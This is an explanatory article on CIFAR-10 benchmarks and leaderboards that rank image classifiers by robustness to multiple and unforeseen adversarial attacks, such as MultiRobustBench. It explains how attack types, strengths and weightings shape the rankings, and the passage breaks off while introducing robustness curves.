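# Leaderboards for defences against multiple and unforeseen attacks on CIFAR-10: what they are for, how they are built, and how they mislead

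## What these leaderboards rank, and why a shared one is useful

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture. Researchers have known since about 2013 that small, deliberate changes to a picture can make an otherwise accurate classifier return the wrong label, and most work on preventing this deals with one kind of change at a time. A smaller line of work aims for multi-attack robustness, meaning that a single classifier stays accurate under several kinds of change, including some it was not trained on. A few public benchmarks measure or rank such classifiers. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) introduced the main one, a leaderboard of the same name. Its pictures come from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 10,000 set aside for testing. The images fall into ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks, so random guessing scores 10%.

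### Attacks, strengths and robust accuracy

A computer stores a CIFAR-10 test picture of a frog as 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, one for each of three colours at each of 1,024 pixels. An attacker might be allowed to raise or lower each number by at most 8. Random changes of that size would do little harm, but the attacker searches for the combination that pushes the classifier furthest from "frog". Against an undefended classifier, this search nearly always succeeds. The resulting picture, called an adversarial example, still looks like a frog to a person, perhaps a slightly grainy one, but the classifier labels it "bird" or "truck".

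Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe an attack by its type and strength. The type is the family of changes the attacker may search. For the frog, it is pixel noise whose largest single change stays under a limit (a bound on the L∞ norm). The strength, written ε, is that limit, here 8/255 on a colour scale from 0 to 1. Each type has its own units. The L2 norm limits the overall Euclidean length of the change. At ε = 0.5, an L2 attacker could shift one of the image's 3,072 numbers by 127 levels and leave the rest alone, or shift all of them by a little over 2 levels each. An L∞ attacker at 8/255 could not make the single large shift but could shift every number by 8 levels, so neither attack's set of allowed changes contains the other's. Other types warp the image, recolour it or alter its compressed JPEG form.

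Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after a given attack at a given strength. Clean accuracy is the same share with no attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines an ideal version of robust accuracy, which counts an image only if the classifier labels it correctly under every change within the limit. Nobody can check every change for a network of useful size, so evaluators run an attack and count the image as safe if the attack finds nothing, though a better search might have found something. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

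The quality of the search depends partly on how much access the attacker has to the model. A white-box attacker knows the whole model and can compute its gradients, which show how the classifier's error changes with each of the image's 3,072 numbers. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the model's outputs. The leaderboards rely mostly on white-box attacks.

The standard defence is adversarial training. At each training step, the designer attacks the current model to generate new adversarial examples, then adjusts the model to label them correctly. This works only partially. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, measured an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier at 95.7% accuracy on clean images and 0% under L∞ noise of 4/255. Adversarial training against that noise raised accuracy under it to 71.0%.

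The protection is narrow, however, so anyone who knows which defence a system uses can choose a different attack. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained a series of CIFAR-10 models, each against one attack type, and tested them on the others. The model trained on L∞ noise had 49.0% accuracy against that noise at 8/255 and 4.8% against warping. The one trained on warping had 53.9% against warping and 0.1% against L∞ noise, and the one trained on recolouring had 65.0% against recolouring and 0% against warping.

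### Known attacks and unforeseen ones

Multi-attack robustness covers two problems that are easily confused. In one, the defender has a list of attacks and wants a model that withstands all of them. The natural measure is union accuracy, the share of images the model still classifies correctly under every attack on the list. Tramèr and Boneh point out that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type of attack, may be robust to neither. They also built a simple artificial classification task and proved that no classifier for it can do better, on average over L∞ and L1 noise of certain sizes, than one that always gives the same answer. (An L1 limit caps the sum of the sizes of all the changes.) The trade-off was milder on CIFAR-10. Their specialised models reached 71.0% against L∞ noise and 66.2% against L1 noise, so a single model without any trade-off could reach at most 66.2%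 on the union, and their best single model reached 61.1%.

In the other problem, the defender does not have the list of attacks. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, call an attack unforeseen if the designer of the defence did not know of it and it leaves the true label of the image unchanged. Their example is advertisers who alter the pixels of their ads to get past blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. Testing a model only against the attack used in training does not measure its robustness to unforeseen attacks, and can favour a model that is worse against them. Kang and colleagues trained models against increasingly strong L∞ noise on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10. As the training strength rose from 4 to 16 levels out of 255, the models' score against L∞ noise rose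 from 72.1 to 89.1, while their average score against six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5.

Whether an attack is unforeseen depends on what the defence's designer knew, so it can change over time. Once somebody publishes an attack, the next designer can train on it.

### What the defender knows: a game

Dai and colleagues put both problems into one framework, a game between a learner and an attacker. It goes in three steps.

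1. The environment fixes a set of attacks, *K*, that can occur in testing, a second set, *K*_learner, that the learner knows about, and a tolerance γ.
2. The learner chooses a training method and produces a model *h*, using the training images and only the attacks in *K*_learner.
3. The learner wins if the error of *h* over *K*, divided by the lowest error that any model of the permitted kind could achieve over *K*, is at most γ.

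If the best attainable error against *K* is 40% and γ is 1.25, the learner wins with any error up to 50%. Dividing by the best attainable error avoids blaming a defence for attacks so strong that no model does well against them. The game allows "error over *K*" to mean the average over attacks, the error at the worst attack, or a separate figure for each one.

The learner's knowledge depends on how the two sets of attacks overlap. It has full knowledge if the sets are identical, partial knowledge if they share only some attacks, and no knowledge if they share none. Dai and colleagues illustrate the last case with a defender who prepares for imperceptible noise but faces an attacker using visible stickers. They place the problem of unforeseen attacks under partial knowledge, which they consider the most realistic case for image classification because published attacks remain available to any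 attacker and new ones will join them.

One defence illustrates each case. MAX training, from Tramèr and Boneh, assumes full knowledge of the attacks. For each training image, the designer runs every attack on the list and trains on the result that does the most damage. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT), from Laidlaw and colleagues, assumes partial knowledge. It trains against a single broad attack, limited by a neural network's estimate of how different two images look, in the hope that this mostly covers narrower attacks. Manifold regularisation, which Jin and Rinard (2020) proposed in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, assumes no knowledge. It uses no adversarial examples and instead penalises the network when random noise changes which of its internal units switch on.

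Laidlaw and colleagues tested all three approaches on CIFAR-10 with the same attacks. They trained their MAX model on all four attack types in the table. The PAT model here is the version that uses a separate network, AlexNet, to judge how different two images look.

| Defence | Trained on | Clean | L∞ (8/255) | L2 (1.0) | Warping | Recolouring | Union of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
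| MAX training | all four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| PAT | a perceptual attack | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |
| Manifold regularisation | no attacks | 72.1% | 36.8% | 43.4% | 28.4% | 63.1% | 21.2% |

Surprisingly, PAT does better than the model with full knowledge against all four attacks, even though it trained on none of them. It does give up 12 points of clean accuracy. PAT's designers ran these experiments and chose the attacks, so the results call for some caution. Still, they suggest that knowing the test attacks in advance does not guarantee the best defence against them.

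Whether a defence counts as having full, partial or no knowledge depends on both the defence and the test. Dai and colleagues file PAT under partial knowledge because its designers tested it on attacks they had not trained on. Read strictly, the definition would make PAT a no-knowledge case against the four attacks in the table, because it was trained on none of them. It becomes a partial-knowledge case when the test also includes a perceptual attack, as MultiRobustBench does. Similarly, a MAX model has full knowledge in a paper that tests it on its training attacks and partial knowledge on a leaderboard that adds others.

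On MultiRobustBench, fifteen of the sixteen models that Dai and colleagues evaluated have partial knowledge of the attacks, and one, manifold regularisation, has none. The leaderboard lists the percentage of its attacks used to train each model, and these percentages are small. They are consistent with a total of 181 conditions, made up of 180 attacks and the untouched image. Training on L1, L2 and L∞ noise at the usual strengths covers 16 of the 181, or 8.84%. PAT's training covers 21, or 11.60%, and manifold regularisation's covers only the untouched image, or 0.55%.

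### Why separate papers could not settle the order

Before there was a shared leaderboard, a reader who wanted to know the best defence against several attacks had to compare results from different papers, each with its own short list of attacks and usually one strength for each. For MAX training on CIFAR-10, for example, Tramèr and Boneh report a union accuracy of 61.1%, while Laidlaw and colleagues report 21.4%. These figures don't contradict each other, but neither means much outside its own table, because the tests differed. Tramèr and Boneh used L∞ noise at 4/255 and L1 noise, on 1,000 test images. Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the strength of the L∞ noise, used different attacks alongside it and trained a different network.

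Researchers who wanted to compare their results with an earlier paper's had to redo the work. To compare their method with Tramèr and Boneh's, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained a new model with the older paper's architecture and attack strengths, and did their best to match its attacks. They were still unsure of the result. They could find no mention of restarts (running the search again from a new starting point), so they suspected that the older accuracies were too high. At least one version of Tramèr and Boneh's paper does give 20 restarts for CIFAR-10.

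Even a single paper's summary can mislead a reader who does not check the arithmetic. Laidlaw and colleagues report each defence's average accuracy on attacks it was not trained on: 48.5% for PAT and 36.2% for manifold regularisation. PAT's figure is the mean of its four attack columns above. The figure for manifold regularisation matches the mean of only three columns, with recolouring left out. Including all four raises it to 42.9% and cuts PAT's lead from about 12 points to under 6.

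RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up, already made results comparable for single attack types by running the same standard package of attacks on every model. On CIFAR-10 it has one board for L∞ noise at 8/255 and another for L2 noise at 0.5, and a model normally appears on the board for the noise it trained against. Its ranking there doesn't reflect how it does against other attacks. The L∞ board would rank the L∞-trained model that Laidlaw and colleagues tested by its 49.0% accuracy against L∞ noise, even though its accuracy against warping was 4.8%.

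### Four uses, and which of them need a rank

People want a shared board for several reasons, and not all of them require anyone to be first.

The most obvious use is comparing defences, which requires a table in which every defence has faced the same attacks. Sometimes the table is enough. PAT is ahead of MAX training in all four attack columns above, so any sensible way of combining those columns puts it ahead. But between PAT and manifold regularisation, one leads on warping and recolouring and the other on both kinds of noise. Choosing between them means deciding how much each attack counts, and a single score is a public version of that decision. Somebody who knows that their attacker will use pixel noise can ignore the score and read the column for that attack.

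Readers need only the table to find a defence's weak spots, which a rank obscures. Manifold regularisation, for example, is plainly weak on warping, but an average would hide this. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their own scores cannot show that a defence systematically fails against one attack type, so their site charts accuracy for each attack type and strength, for up to five defences at once.

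A record of progress needs a number that keeps its meaning over the years. A rank serves badly because a model drops down the list whenever a better one arrives, even though the model itself hasn't changed. RobustBench can use a single column, robust accuracy against L∞ noise at 8/255. The best result was 65.87% for a paper from October 2020 and 66.56% for one from March 2021, and this gain of 0.69 points is a direct comparison because the noise strength stayed fixed. With 180 columns, someone has to combine them or track each one separately. Dai and colleagues also plan to add new attack types as they appear, which improves coverage but makes old and new results incomparable unless someone tests all the old entries again.

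Of a leaderboard's uses, serving as a public target depends most on a single rank, because first place attracts effort in a way that a grid of 180 accuracies for each model does not. Croce and colleagues hope that a leaderboard will speed up the field by making the most successful ideas easy to identify, and Dai and colleagues hope that theirs will inspire stronger defences. A target also tempts people to optimise for the measure itself, which is why Kang and colleagues ask designers not to train on the attacks in their test.

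There is therefore a stronger case for publishing the whole table than for publishing the rank. With a little work, readers can use the accuracies alone for three of the four purposes. They can also compute a different ranking from the accuracies, but can't recover the accuracies from a rank.

### Three benchmarks, and why they use CIFAR-10

The first of the three benchmarks appeared in August 2019, when Kang and colleagues published ImageNet-UA and a smaller counterpart, CIFAR-10-UA (UA stands for "unforeseen attacks"). The CIFAR-10 suite has five attack types (L∞, L2, L1, JPEG and elastic warping) at six strengths each. Designers commonly train on L∞ and L2, so most defences would not have been trained on the other three. The suite is more a measuring kit than a running contest. It comes with the strengths and with reference accuracies from models trained directly against each attack, so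 others can score a defence without training anything themselves.

RobustBench followed in October 2020. By its 2021 revision it held more than 120 evaluations, and more than 80 of the models were available to download, so researchers could also test new attacks on them. It has boards for L∞ and L2 noise and for common corruptions such as blur, which involve no attacker. Croce and colleagues said future boards could cover combinations of several norms and a broad set of attacks unseen in training.

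MultiRobustBench took up that task in 2023, with two of the same researchers, Vikash Sehwag and Prateek Mittal. It runs nine attack types at 20 strengths each, which makes 180 attacks per model and 2,880 results for the first 16 models. The attack types are three kinds of norm-bounded noise, two attacks on the JPEG form, two kinds of warping, recolouring and a perceptual attack. Six of the models were trained on a single norm, five on a combination of three norms, and three with a regularisation method designed to carry robustness over to new attacks. The other two used PAT and manifold regularisation. The leaderboard ranks models separately by average and worst-case performance. In December 2025 the site still listed the same nine types and 20 strengths, for CIFAR-10 alone, and invited submissions of new defences and attacks.

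Leaderboards use such small images mostly to save computation. Dai and colleagues report that their evaluation takes a very long time to run on large networks and large image sets such as ImageNet. A typical ImageNet input is 224 by 224 pixels, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and each attack must process an image many times. The benchmark also needs three reference models for each attack, all made by adversarial training, which is itself slow.

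CIFAR-10 also had more defences than ImageNet. In 2021 RobustBench listed 63 models for L∞ noise on CIFAR-10 and six on ImageNet. For L2 noise, it listed 18 on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet. Methods that train on several attacks at once are even rarer on large images, because training time grows with the number of attacks. This is why Laidlaw and colleagues ran MAX training only on CIFAR-10.

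## Choosing the attack types

A picture of a frog can be altered in endless ways and still look like a frog, but a benchmark can test only a few of them. Dai and colleagues chose nine attack types for MultiRobustBench's ranking. Their choice partly determines which defences rank highest, because a defence's performance against any other attack doesn't affect its score.

### How the nine ranked attacks work

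All nine attacks search for a change that makes the classifier err. They differ in what the attacker can adjust, and by how much. In a 2023 revision of the paper that introduced CIFAR-10-UA, Kang and colleagues write their own attacks in a common form, which also helps in comparing these nine:

x′ = A(x, δ), where the size of δ is at most ε.

Here x is the original image, δ is a list of numbers that the attacker controls, and A is the rule that turns x and δ into an altered image x′. The attacker repeatedly computes how the classifier's error would change with each number in δ, adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that raises the error, and pulls δ back if it exceeds the limit. Researchers call this projected gradient descent (PGD). Some of the nine attacks differ from the form in their details, as the table shows.

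| Attack | What the attacker adjusts | What restrains the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | every colour value | a cap on the largest single change |
| L2 | every colour value | a cap on the Euclidean length of the change |
| L1 | every colour value | a cap on the sum of the changes |
| L∞ JPEG | values in the compressed image | a cap on the largest single change |
| L1 JPEG | values in the compressed image | a cap on the sum of the changes |
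| StAdv | a shift for each pixel | a penalty when neighbours move differently |
| Elastic | a shift for each pixel, blurred before use | a cap on the largest shift before blurring |
| ReColor | a function from old colours to new ones | a penalty when neighbours change differently |
| LPIPS | every colour value | a cap on how different the images look to a neural network |

For pixel noise, the rule A adds δ to the image, so δ has 3,072 numbers. The L1 limit behaves differently from the other two. Five of the ranked models trained on an L1 limit of 2,000 levels, among other attacks. Within that limit, an attacker could change eight numbers by 250 levels each, or all 3,072 by about two-thirds of a level. The attacker usually prefers the first option. The L1 attack in Kang and colleagues' original suite ranks the numbers at each step by their influence on the classifier's error, pushes the most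 influential ones to the end of their range until it reaches the limit, and averages the result with earlier steps.

The JPEG attacks alter the compressed form of an image. JPEG compression cuts a picture into small patches and describes each one as a mixture of wave patterns, from a flat tone to fine stripes and checks. The attacker changes the amounts in the mixture, and a decoder turns the new mixture back into pixels. Since each pattern covers a whole patch, changing one amount can alter every pixel in the patch. JPEG compression rounds the amounts, which leaves the attacker without a useful gradient, so Kang and colleagues had to make that step differentiable.

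StAdv moves pixels around. The attacker controls a flow field, which holds a horizontal and a vertical shift for each of the 1,024 pixels. Each pixel takes its new value from the shifted position in the original image, or from a blend of the nearest pixels if that position falls between them. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have brightnesses of 200 and 100. If the first takes its value from a point three-tenths of the way towards the second, its new brightness is 170. A person would hardly notice a shift of three-tenths of a pixel, but it changes the brightness by 30 levels, almost four times what an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows. This helps explain why training on small pixel noise gives so little protection against warping.

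To keep the warp smooth, the StAdv attacker minimises a sum of two terms:

(adversarial loss) + τ × (roughness of the flow field).

The adversarial loss falls as the classifier favours a wrong label more strongly. The roughness rises when neighbouring pixels move differently, and τ sets its weight. Dai and colleagues set τ to 0.0025/ε, so the same roughness adds a smaller penalty as the attack strength ε increases.

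Elastic is based on StAdv but makes the distortion smooth in a different way. The attacker chooses a shift for each pixel, none larger than ε, and a Gaussian blur then averages each shift with those around it. Neighbouring pixels therefore move together, and the picture bends smoothly. The blur rules out the abrupt local shifts that a StAdv attacker can still make when the harm to the classifier outweighs the penalty.

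ReColor uses the same kind of sum as StAdv, but changes colours instead of positions. The attacker adjusts a function that maps each colour to a new one, and the sum includes a penalty when neighbouring pixels change colour differently. The attack might turn the frog's greens slightly brown and leave the dark water unchanged.

The LPIPS attack can change any colour value by any amount, as long as the altered image stays close to the original as measured by learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS). This measure feeds both images to a trained network, here AlexNet, and calculates the distance between the network's internal responses. The benchmark runs two searches under this limit, both from Laidlaw and colleagues, and counts an image as safe only if it survives both. Perceptual PGD (PPGD) takes a step that raises the classifier's error and then brings the image back inside the limit.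 The Lagrange perceptual attack (LPA) replaces the hard limit with a penalty for distance, which it trades off against the classifier's error.

### What an attack needs to qualify

The most basic requirement is that an attack leaves the true class recognisable. If it turns a picture of a frog into a grey smear, a classifier's failure to output "frog" is not an error. Kang and colleagues checked this for eight attacks in their revised suite by paying people to label attacked ImageNet pictures. Four raters saw each picture, and the majority vote decided the label. Raters could also mark a picture as too corrupted to label. They correctly labelled 95.4% of unattacked pictures and between 90.0% and 93.4% of pictures for each of seven attacks. The exception was Glitch, which greys out the picture, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar. Raters labelled 80.2%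 of those pictures correctly and marked 16.0% as corrupted or ambiguous.

Glitch stayed in the suite anyway. Nobody should expect a classifier to reach 95% against it, because some of the accuracy any model loses is on pictures that people can't read either. The study also used ImageNet photographs attacked at medium strength. CIFAR-10 pictures have far less detail, and stronger attacks destroy more of it, so the result doesn't automatically apply to MultiRobustBench. Dai and colleagues publish samples of every attack at every strength, so readers can check the images themselves.

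An attack also has to be strong, which in practice means it must be differentiable, so that the attacker can follow gradients. Kang and colleagues found that a random search that tried 1,000 settings per image left accuracy at 74.1%, while a gradient-based search cut it to 7.2%.

A weak attack can rank defences in the wrong order as well as overstate their accuracy. Kang and colleagues ran their eight attacks on several ImageNet models, first with random settings and then with optimised ones. The table shows each model's average accuracy. AugMix, DeepAugment and Mixup are ways of distorting or blending the training images without attacking the model.

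| ResNet-50 model | Random settings | Optimised attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| Mixup | 59.9% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training, L2 noise | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| Adversarial training, L∞ noise | 40.6% | 10.0% |

The two adversarially trained models rank last when the attacks use random settings and first when the settings are optimised. Designers who relied on a benchmark with weak attacks would have had reason to give up adversarial training.

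Requiring gradients makes the suite favour attacks that are convenient to run, though. Kang and colleagues avoided attacks that rely on image-generating networks, which are hard to bound and sometimes unstable, and attacks that need brute-force search, which are slow. These are good reasons to leave an attack out of a benchmark, but a real attacker could still use it.

Finally, the attack types should differ from one another, or the benchmark will test the same weakness several times. One way to check is to train a model on one attack and measure how well it resists another. Kang and colleagues did this on their 100-class subset of ImageNet, using a scale on which 100 roughly matches the accuracy of models trained on the test attack itself. Against L∞ noise, an ordinary model scored 7.3, a model trained on Elastic scored 31, one trained on L1 noise scored 59, and one trained on L2 noise scored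 79.6. By this test, L2 nearly duplicates L∞, L1 overlaps with it less, and Elastic differs from it the most.

Whether protection against one attack type carries over to another can depend on the attack's strength. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, ran 32 attacks of five types and concluded that only a wide range of strengths can show whether protection carries over. In their later work on the 100-class subset, a model trained on L2 noise seemed to resist Elastic well at small strengths, but the protection vanished at large ones. Protection also isn't equal in both directions. As the L∞ strength used in training rose from 4 to 32 levels, the score against L2 noise fell from 73.6 to 41.9, so testing a model trained on strong L∞ noise makes the two types appear to overlap much less than testing one trained on L2.

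### What the ranking leaves out

MultiRobustBench's site also gives results for attacks that do not count towards the ranking. Several of them change the whole image at once. An affine attack shifts, rotates, scales or shears it by adjusting six numbers, and a perspective attack adjusts eight. Attacks on hue, saturation, brightness and contrast adjust one number each. Dai and colleagues left all of these out of the ranking because they found the geometric ones much easier to withstand than StAdv, and the colour ones much weaker than ReColor. The difference between the geometric attacks and StAdv is unsurprising, since StAdv can adjust 2,048 numbers.

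Leaving these attacks out saves computing time and barely changes the ranking, because nearly every defence survives them and they add about the same amount to every score. However, they are also the changes a classifier is most likely to meet by accident, when someone tilts the camera or the light is poor. If one defence did badly on them, a user would want to know, but would have to search the site's charts to find out.

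Snow, fog and Gabor attacks are on the site but not in the ranking, for another reason. All three come from the first version of ImageNet-UA, and the first version of CIFAR-10-UA did not include them. Dai and colleagues explain that they ranked models on Elastic and the JPEG attacks because those were the attacks in the ImageNet-UA suite aimed at CIFAR-10. Snow scatters flakes over the picture at random, and the attacker adjusts their brightness and direction. Fog draws cloudy textures with a standard graphics method, and the attacker adjusts the method's parameters. Gabor covers the picture with striped noise whose orientation and bandwidth the attacker controls.

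That explanation is much weaker now, because the 2023 revision by Kang and colleagues includes CIFAR-10 settings for all three. MultiRobustBench kept its original nine types after that revision, so none of its ranked attacks is designed mainly to cover part of the picture, the way dirt, weather and stickers do.

The leaderboard omits patch attacks, a class that includes stickers and allows unlimited changes within a small region. Dai and colleagues say that their leaderboard is meant to reflect performance across diverse imperceptible attacks, so visible patches fall outside its scope. This boundary is reasonable but slightly awkward, because the leaderboard cannot test their own example of a defender surprised by stickers.

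In a 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues mention further candidates, including attacks that limit the change by Wasserstein distance, a measure of how much brightness the attacker moves across the picture and how far. They argue that no list of attacks can be complete, because people will keep inventing them, and that designers should therefore provide a quick way to update a model after somebody finds a new one. If they are right, a leaderboard's suite is a non-random sample from an open-ended population of attacks.

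### What other suites contain

The first version of ImageNet-UA averages a defence's scores on six attacks: L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. Kang and colleagues excluded the common training attacks, L∞ and L2, and the same rule leaves only L1, Elastic and JPEG in CIFAR-10-UA. MultiRobustBench, in contrast, includes L∞ and L2 in its ranking.

The later version has nineteen attacks, none of which is ordinary pixel noise. Kang and colleagues picked eight as the core, for their variety and because they remained effective against models of different sizes. JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor carry over from the first version, and Glitch appeared above. The other three are:

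- Wood, which lays concentric rings over the picture like the grain in a plank.
- Kaleidoscope, which lays randomly coloured polygons over it and adjusts their colours and the shading of their borders.
- Pixel, which divides the picture into blocks and adjusts how far each one fades into its average colour.

The suite's score is the average of a model's accuracy against these eight core attacks, at one strength each. Designers can use the other eleven attacks to tune their defences, so that the core stays unforeseen. Of these eleven, Whirlpool twists parts of the picture, Klotski slides blocks of it around, Prison lays grey bars across it and alters only the pixels inside the bars, and Mix blends in a picture from another class. A strong enough blend would break the rule about the true class, because it would be a picture of something else. The human study did not check for this, as it covered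 only the core attacks.

The two suites address the same question and both have a version for CIFAR-10, but they share only two of their main attack types, Elastic and JPEG. One result suggests they may still favour the same defences. The model in first place on MultiRobustBench's average board uses the Meta Noise Generator (MNG), a method by Madaan and colleagues. It trains on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks chosen at random, and pushes the model to give similar answers on clean, attacked and artificially noisy versions of a picture. Kang and colleagues tested an MNG model on the new CIFAR-10-UA, and it averaged 51.1%, against 39.8% for a model trained on L∞ noise and 7.4% for an ordinary one. Their main text describes the gain as a rise from 21.4%, but that is the figure for the weaker baseline, a model trained on L2 noise. The MNG model they tested may well be the one that leads MultiRobustBench's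 board, as the two clean accuracies are 88.9% and 88.87%.

This suggests that MNG's success on MultiRobustBench is not due only to the benchmark's choice of nine attacks. But MNG is only one method, and the comparison gives little evidence about whether the suites would rank defences with closer scores in the same order.

CARBEN, a 2022 benchmark by Hsiung and colleagues, covers a case that both of these suites leave out, where an attacker uses several attacks on the same picture. It chains L∞ noise with rotation and with changes of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, and searches for the order that does the most damage. The order matters because each step works on the result of the one before. For example, rotating a noisy picture blends neighbouring pixels and can smear the noise, while noise added after the rotation stays sharp.

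Dai and colleagues argue that, apart from the noise, CARBEN's component attacks are much weaker than StAdv and ReColor, even though people can see them more easily. They conclude that CARBEN's accuracies do not reflect multi-attack robustness well. They also object that CARBEN runs each attack at a single strength and reports raw accuracy, which depends on how hard the chosen attacks are. Pin-Yu Chen is an author of both benchmarks, so this is not simply one team criticising a rival.

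The criticism of the individual attacks seems fair, especially given how badly weak attacks ranked the ImageNet models discussed above, but it doesn't apply to chaining itself. MultiRobustBench runs its nine attacks separately, so a defence could do well on it and still fail when an attacker slightly warps and recolours the same picture. Chaining StAdv, ReColor and pixel noise would answer the criticism and also test for this, but it would require a larger search.

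### The suite as a set of weights

An average over attacks gives each one a weight, even if nobody chose the weights deliberately. In the framework of Dai and colleagues, the weights stand for how often an attacker uses each attack. The average board assumes that all attacks are equally likely, and every type has 20 strengths, so every type gets the same weight. A kind of attack therefore counts for more when the suite includes more versions of it. The table leaves out the untouched image, which makes up about half a percent of the score.

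| Family | Ranked types | Share if types count equally | Share if families count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise and JPEG | L1, L2, L∞, L1 JPEG, L∞ JPEG | 56% | 25% |
| Warping | StAdv, Elastic | 22% | 25% |
| Recolouring | ReColor | 11% | 25% |
| Perceptual | LPIPS | 11% | 25% |

More than half of the score comes from some form of noise. This matters because the defences that do best overall are not the ones that do best on warping, which Dai and colleagues found to be generally the hardest kind of attack to withstand. They score each defence as a percentage of the accuracy that a small model reaches when trained directly on the attack. A model trained on L∞ noise has the best average score for Elastic, 38.48, but ranks seventh on the average leaderboard. PAT, the perceptual training method, has the best for StAdv, 50.35, but ranks sixth.

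The model in first place has an overall score of 67.76. It holds neither record, so it must average less than 44.4 on the two warping types and more than 74 on everything else. If warping made up half of the score, the model's total could not exceed about 59. Whether it would still come first depends on how the other models did, but 67.76 is a much better measure of its resistance to noise than of its resistance to warping.

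#### An example where the winner changes

Laidlaw and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L∞ noise, L2 noise, warping and recolouring. Averaged over the four attacks, PAT leads manifold regularisation by 48.5% to 42.9%. Suppose that the benchmark's organisers add three more kinds of pixel noise, and that each defence's accuracy on each of them equals its average on L∞ and L2 noise, which is 31.0% for PAT and 40.1% for manifold regularisation.

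| Defence | Each of five noise attacks | Warping | Recolouring | Average of seven attacks | Average of three families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT | 31.0% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 41.0% | 54.3% |
| Manifold regularisation | 40.1% | 28.4% | 63.1% | 41.7% | 43.9% |

Manifold regularisation now has the higher plain average, though neither model has changed and the new attacks add no information to the old ones. Merging the five noise attacks into one family puts PAT back in the lead by more than 10 points.

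Manifold regularisation ranks fourth or fifth on MultiRobustBench's average board, above PAT. The weights probably don't explain all of this, because with five noise attacks, two warping attacks and one recolouring attack, the same accuracies would leave PAT ahead by about 44% to 40%. The boards also differ in attack strengths and scoring, and Elastic may affect the two models quite differently from how StAdv does.

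Dropping an attack can change a ranking as much as adding attacks. Kang and colleagues list the accuracies of ten ImageNet models against each of their eight core attacks. DINOv2, a large network that learned from unlabelled images, ranks first with an average of 27.7%. A vision transformer trained on L∞ noise is second with 25.8%. But DINOv2 gets 46.2% on the Kaleidoscope attack, compared with the transformer's 8.1%. Without Kaleidoscope, the transformer leads with 28.3%, a ConvNeXt network trained on L∞ noise is second with 25.2%, and DINOv2 drops to third with 25.1%.

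Kaleidoscope is also unusual in the suite. Random polygons, chosen without any search, cut the accuracy of another model trained on L∞ noise from 71.1% to 10.2%, while random settings for the other seven attacks left it at 57.7% or more. Much of the damage seems to come from the clutter itself. Someone who cares about clutter has reason to keep Kaleidoscope, while someone mainly interested in attacks that exploit the model's gradients might leave it out. They would then pick different models as best from the same data.

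#### Which attacks belong together

Counting attacks by family avoids rewarding duplicates, but people can still disagree about what counts as a family. The obvious way is to group attacks by mechanism, as in the table of shares, where StAdv and Elastic are in the same family because both move pixels.

The results don't always match that grouping. Dai and colleagues trained networks of four sizes with PAT. At each attack type's worst strength, the larger networks tended to do better on StAdv and ReColor, while the smaller ones did better on all the other types, including Elastic. This suggests that StAdv has more in common with ReColor than with Elastic, the other warping attack. Different models hold the records for StAdv and Elastic, which also counts against grouping them together.

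The effect of extra training data suggests another way to group the attacks. Adding a million synthetic images improved the worst-strength scores on the three kinds of pixel noise, both JPEG attacks and LPIPS. It did not help on Elastic, and scores on StAdv and ReColor fell significantly. This supports grouping JPEG with pixel noise and suggests that LPIPS might belong there too. The noise family would then include six of the nine attacks and carry two-thirds of the weight on the average board. Because extra data helps on all six, a designer who wants to climb that board has good reason to collect more, even if it makes the model worse against recolouring.

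There is probably no correct grouping, and nobody has figures for how often real attackers use each type. A sensible precaution is to recompute the average under two or three plausible groupings and see whether the same defence still ranks first. The site partly supports this by letting users select attack types and see new scores for them, although the official ranks stay the same. If the leader changes with the grouping, the choice between the top defences depends on which attacks the reader is worried about.

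Duplicate attacks do not affect the worst-case board, because a second copy of an attack cannot lower the minimum. But this board weights attacks even more unevenly, since a defence's score depends entirely on the single attack and strength where it does worst. Dai and colleagues found that Elastic dominated the worst-case result in the experiment with extra data. Had they left Elastic out of the suite, as they did with fog and snow, the worst-case scores would have measured robustness to other attacks.

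## Choosing the strengths at which each attack is run

StAdv can move pixels so little that almost any classifier still labels the image correctly, or so far that the object in the image is hard to recognise. Anyone building a benchmark therefore has to choose both the attack types and the strengths at which to run each one. The choice of strengths can change which defence ranks first even if the attacks, models and scoring stay the same.

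### Why one strength is not enough

Kang and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on L2 noise, and it resisted Elastic, a warping attack, at small strengths but not at large ones. Testing at only one end of the range would have given a misleading picture of how well training on L2 noise protects against warping.

The natural remedy is a robustness curve, which plots accuracy against attack strength. To draw one, an evaluator finds the smallest strength at which the attack succeeds on each image. These values determine the accuracy at every strength. Suppose the attack first succeeds on five frog pictures at 2, 3, 5, 9 and 12 levels of L∞ noise. Accuracy is then 80% at 2 levels, where the attack succeeds on one picture, and 40% at 8 levels, where it succeeds on three.

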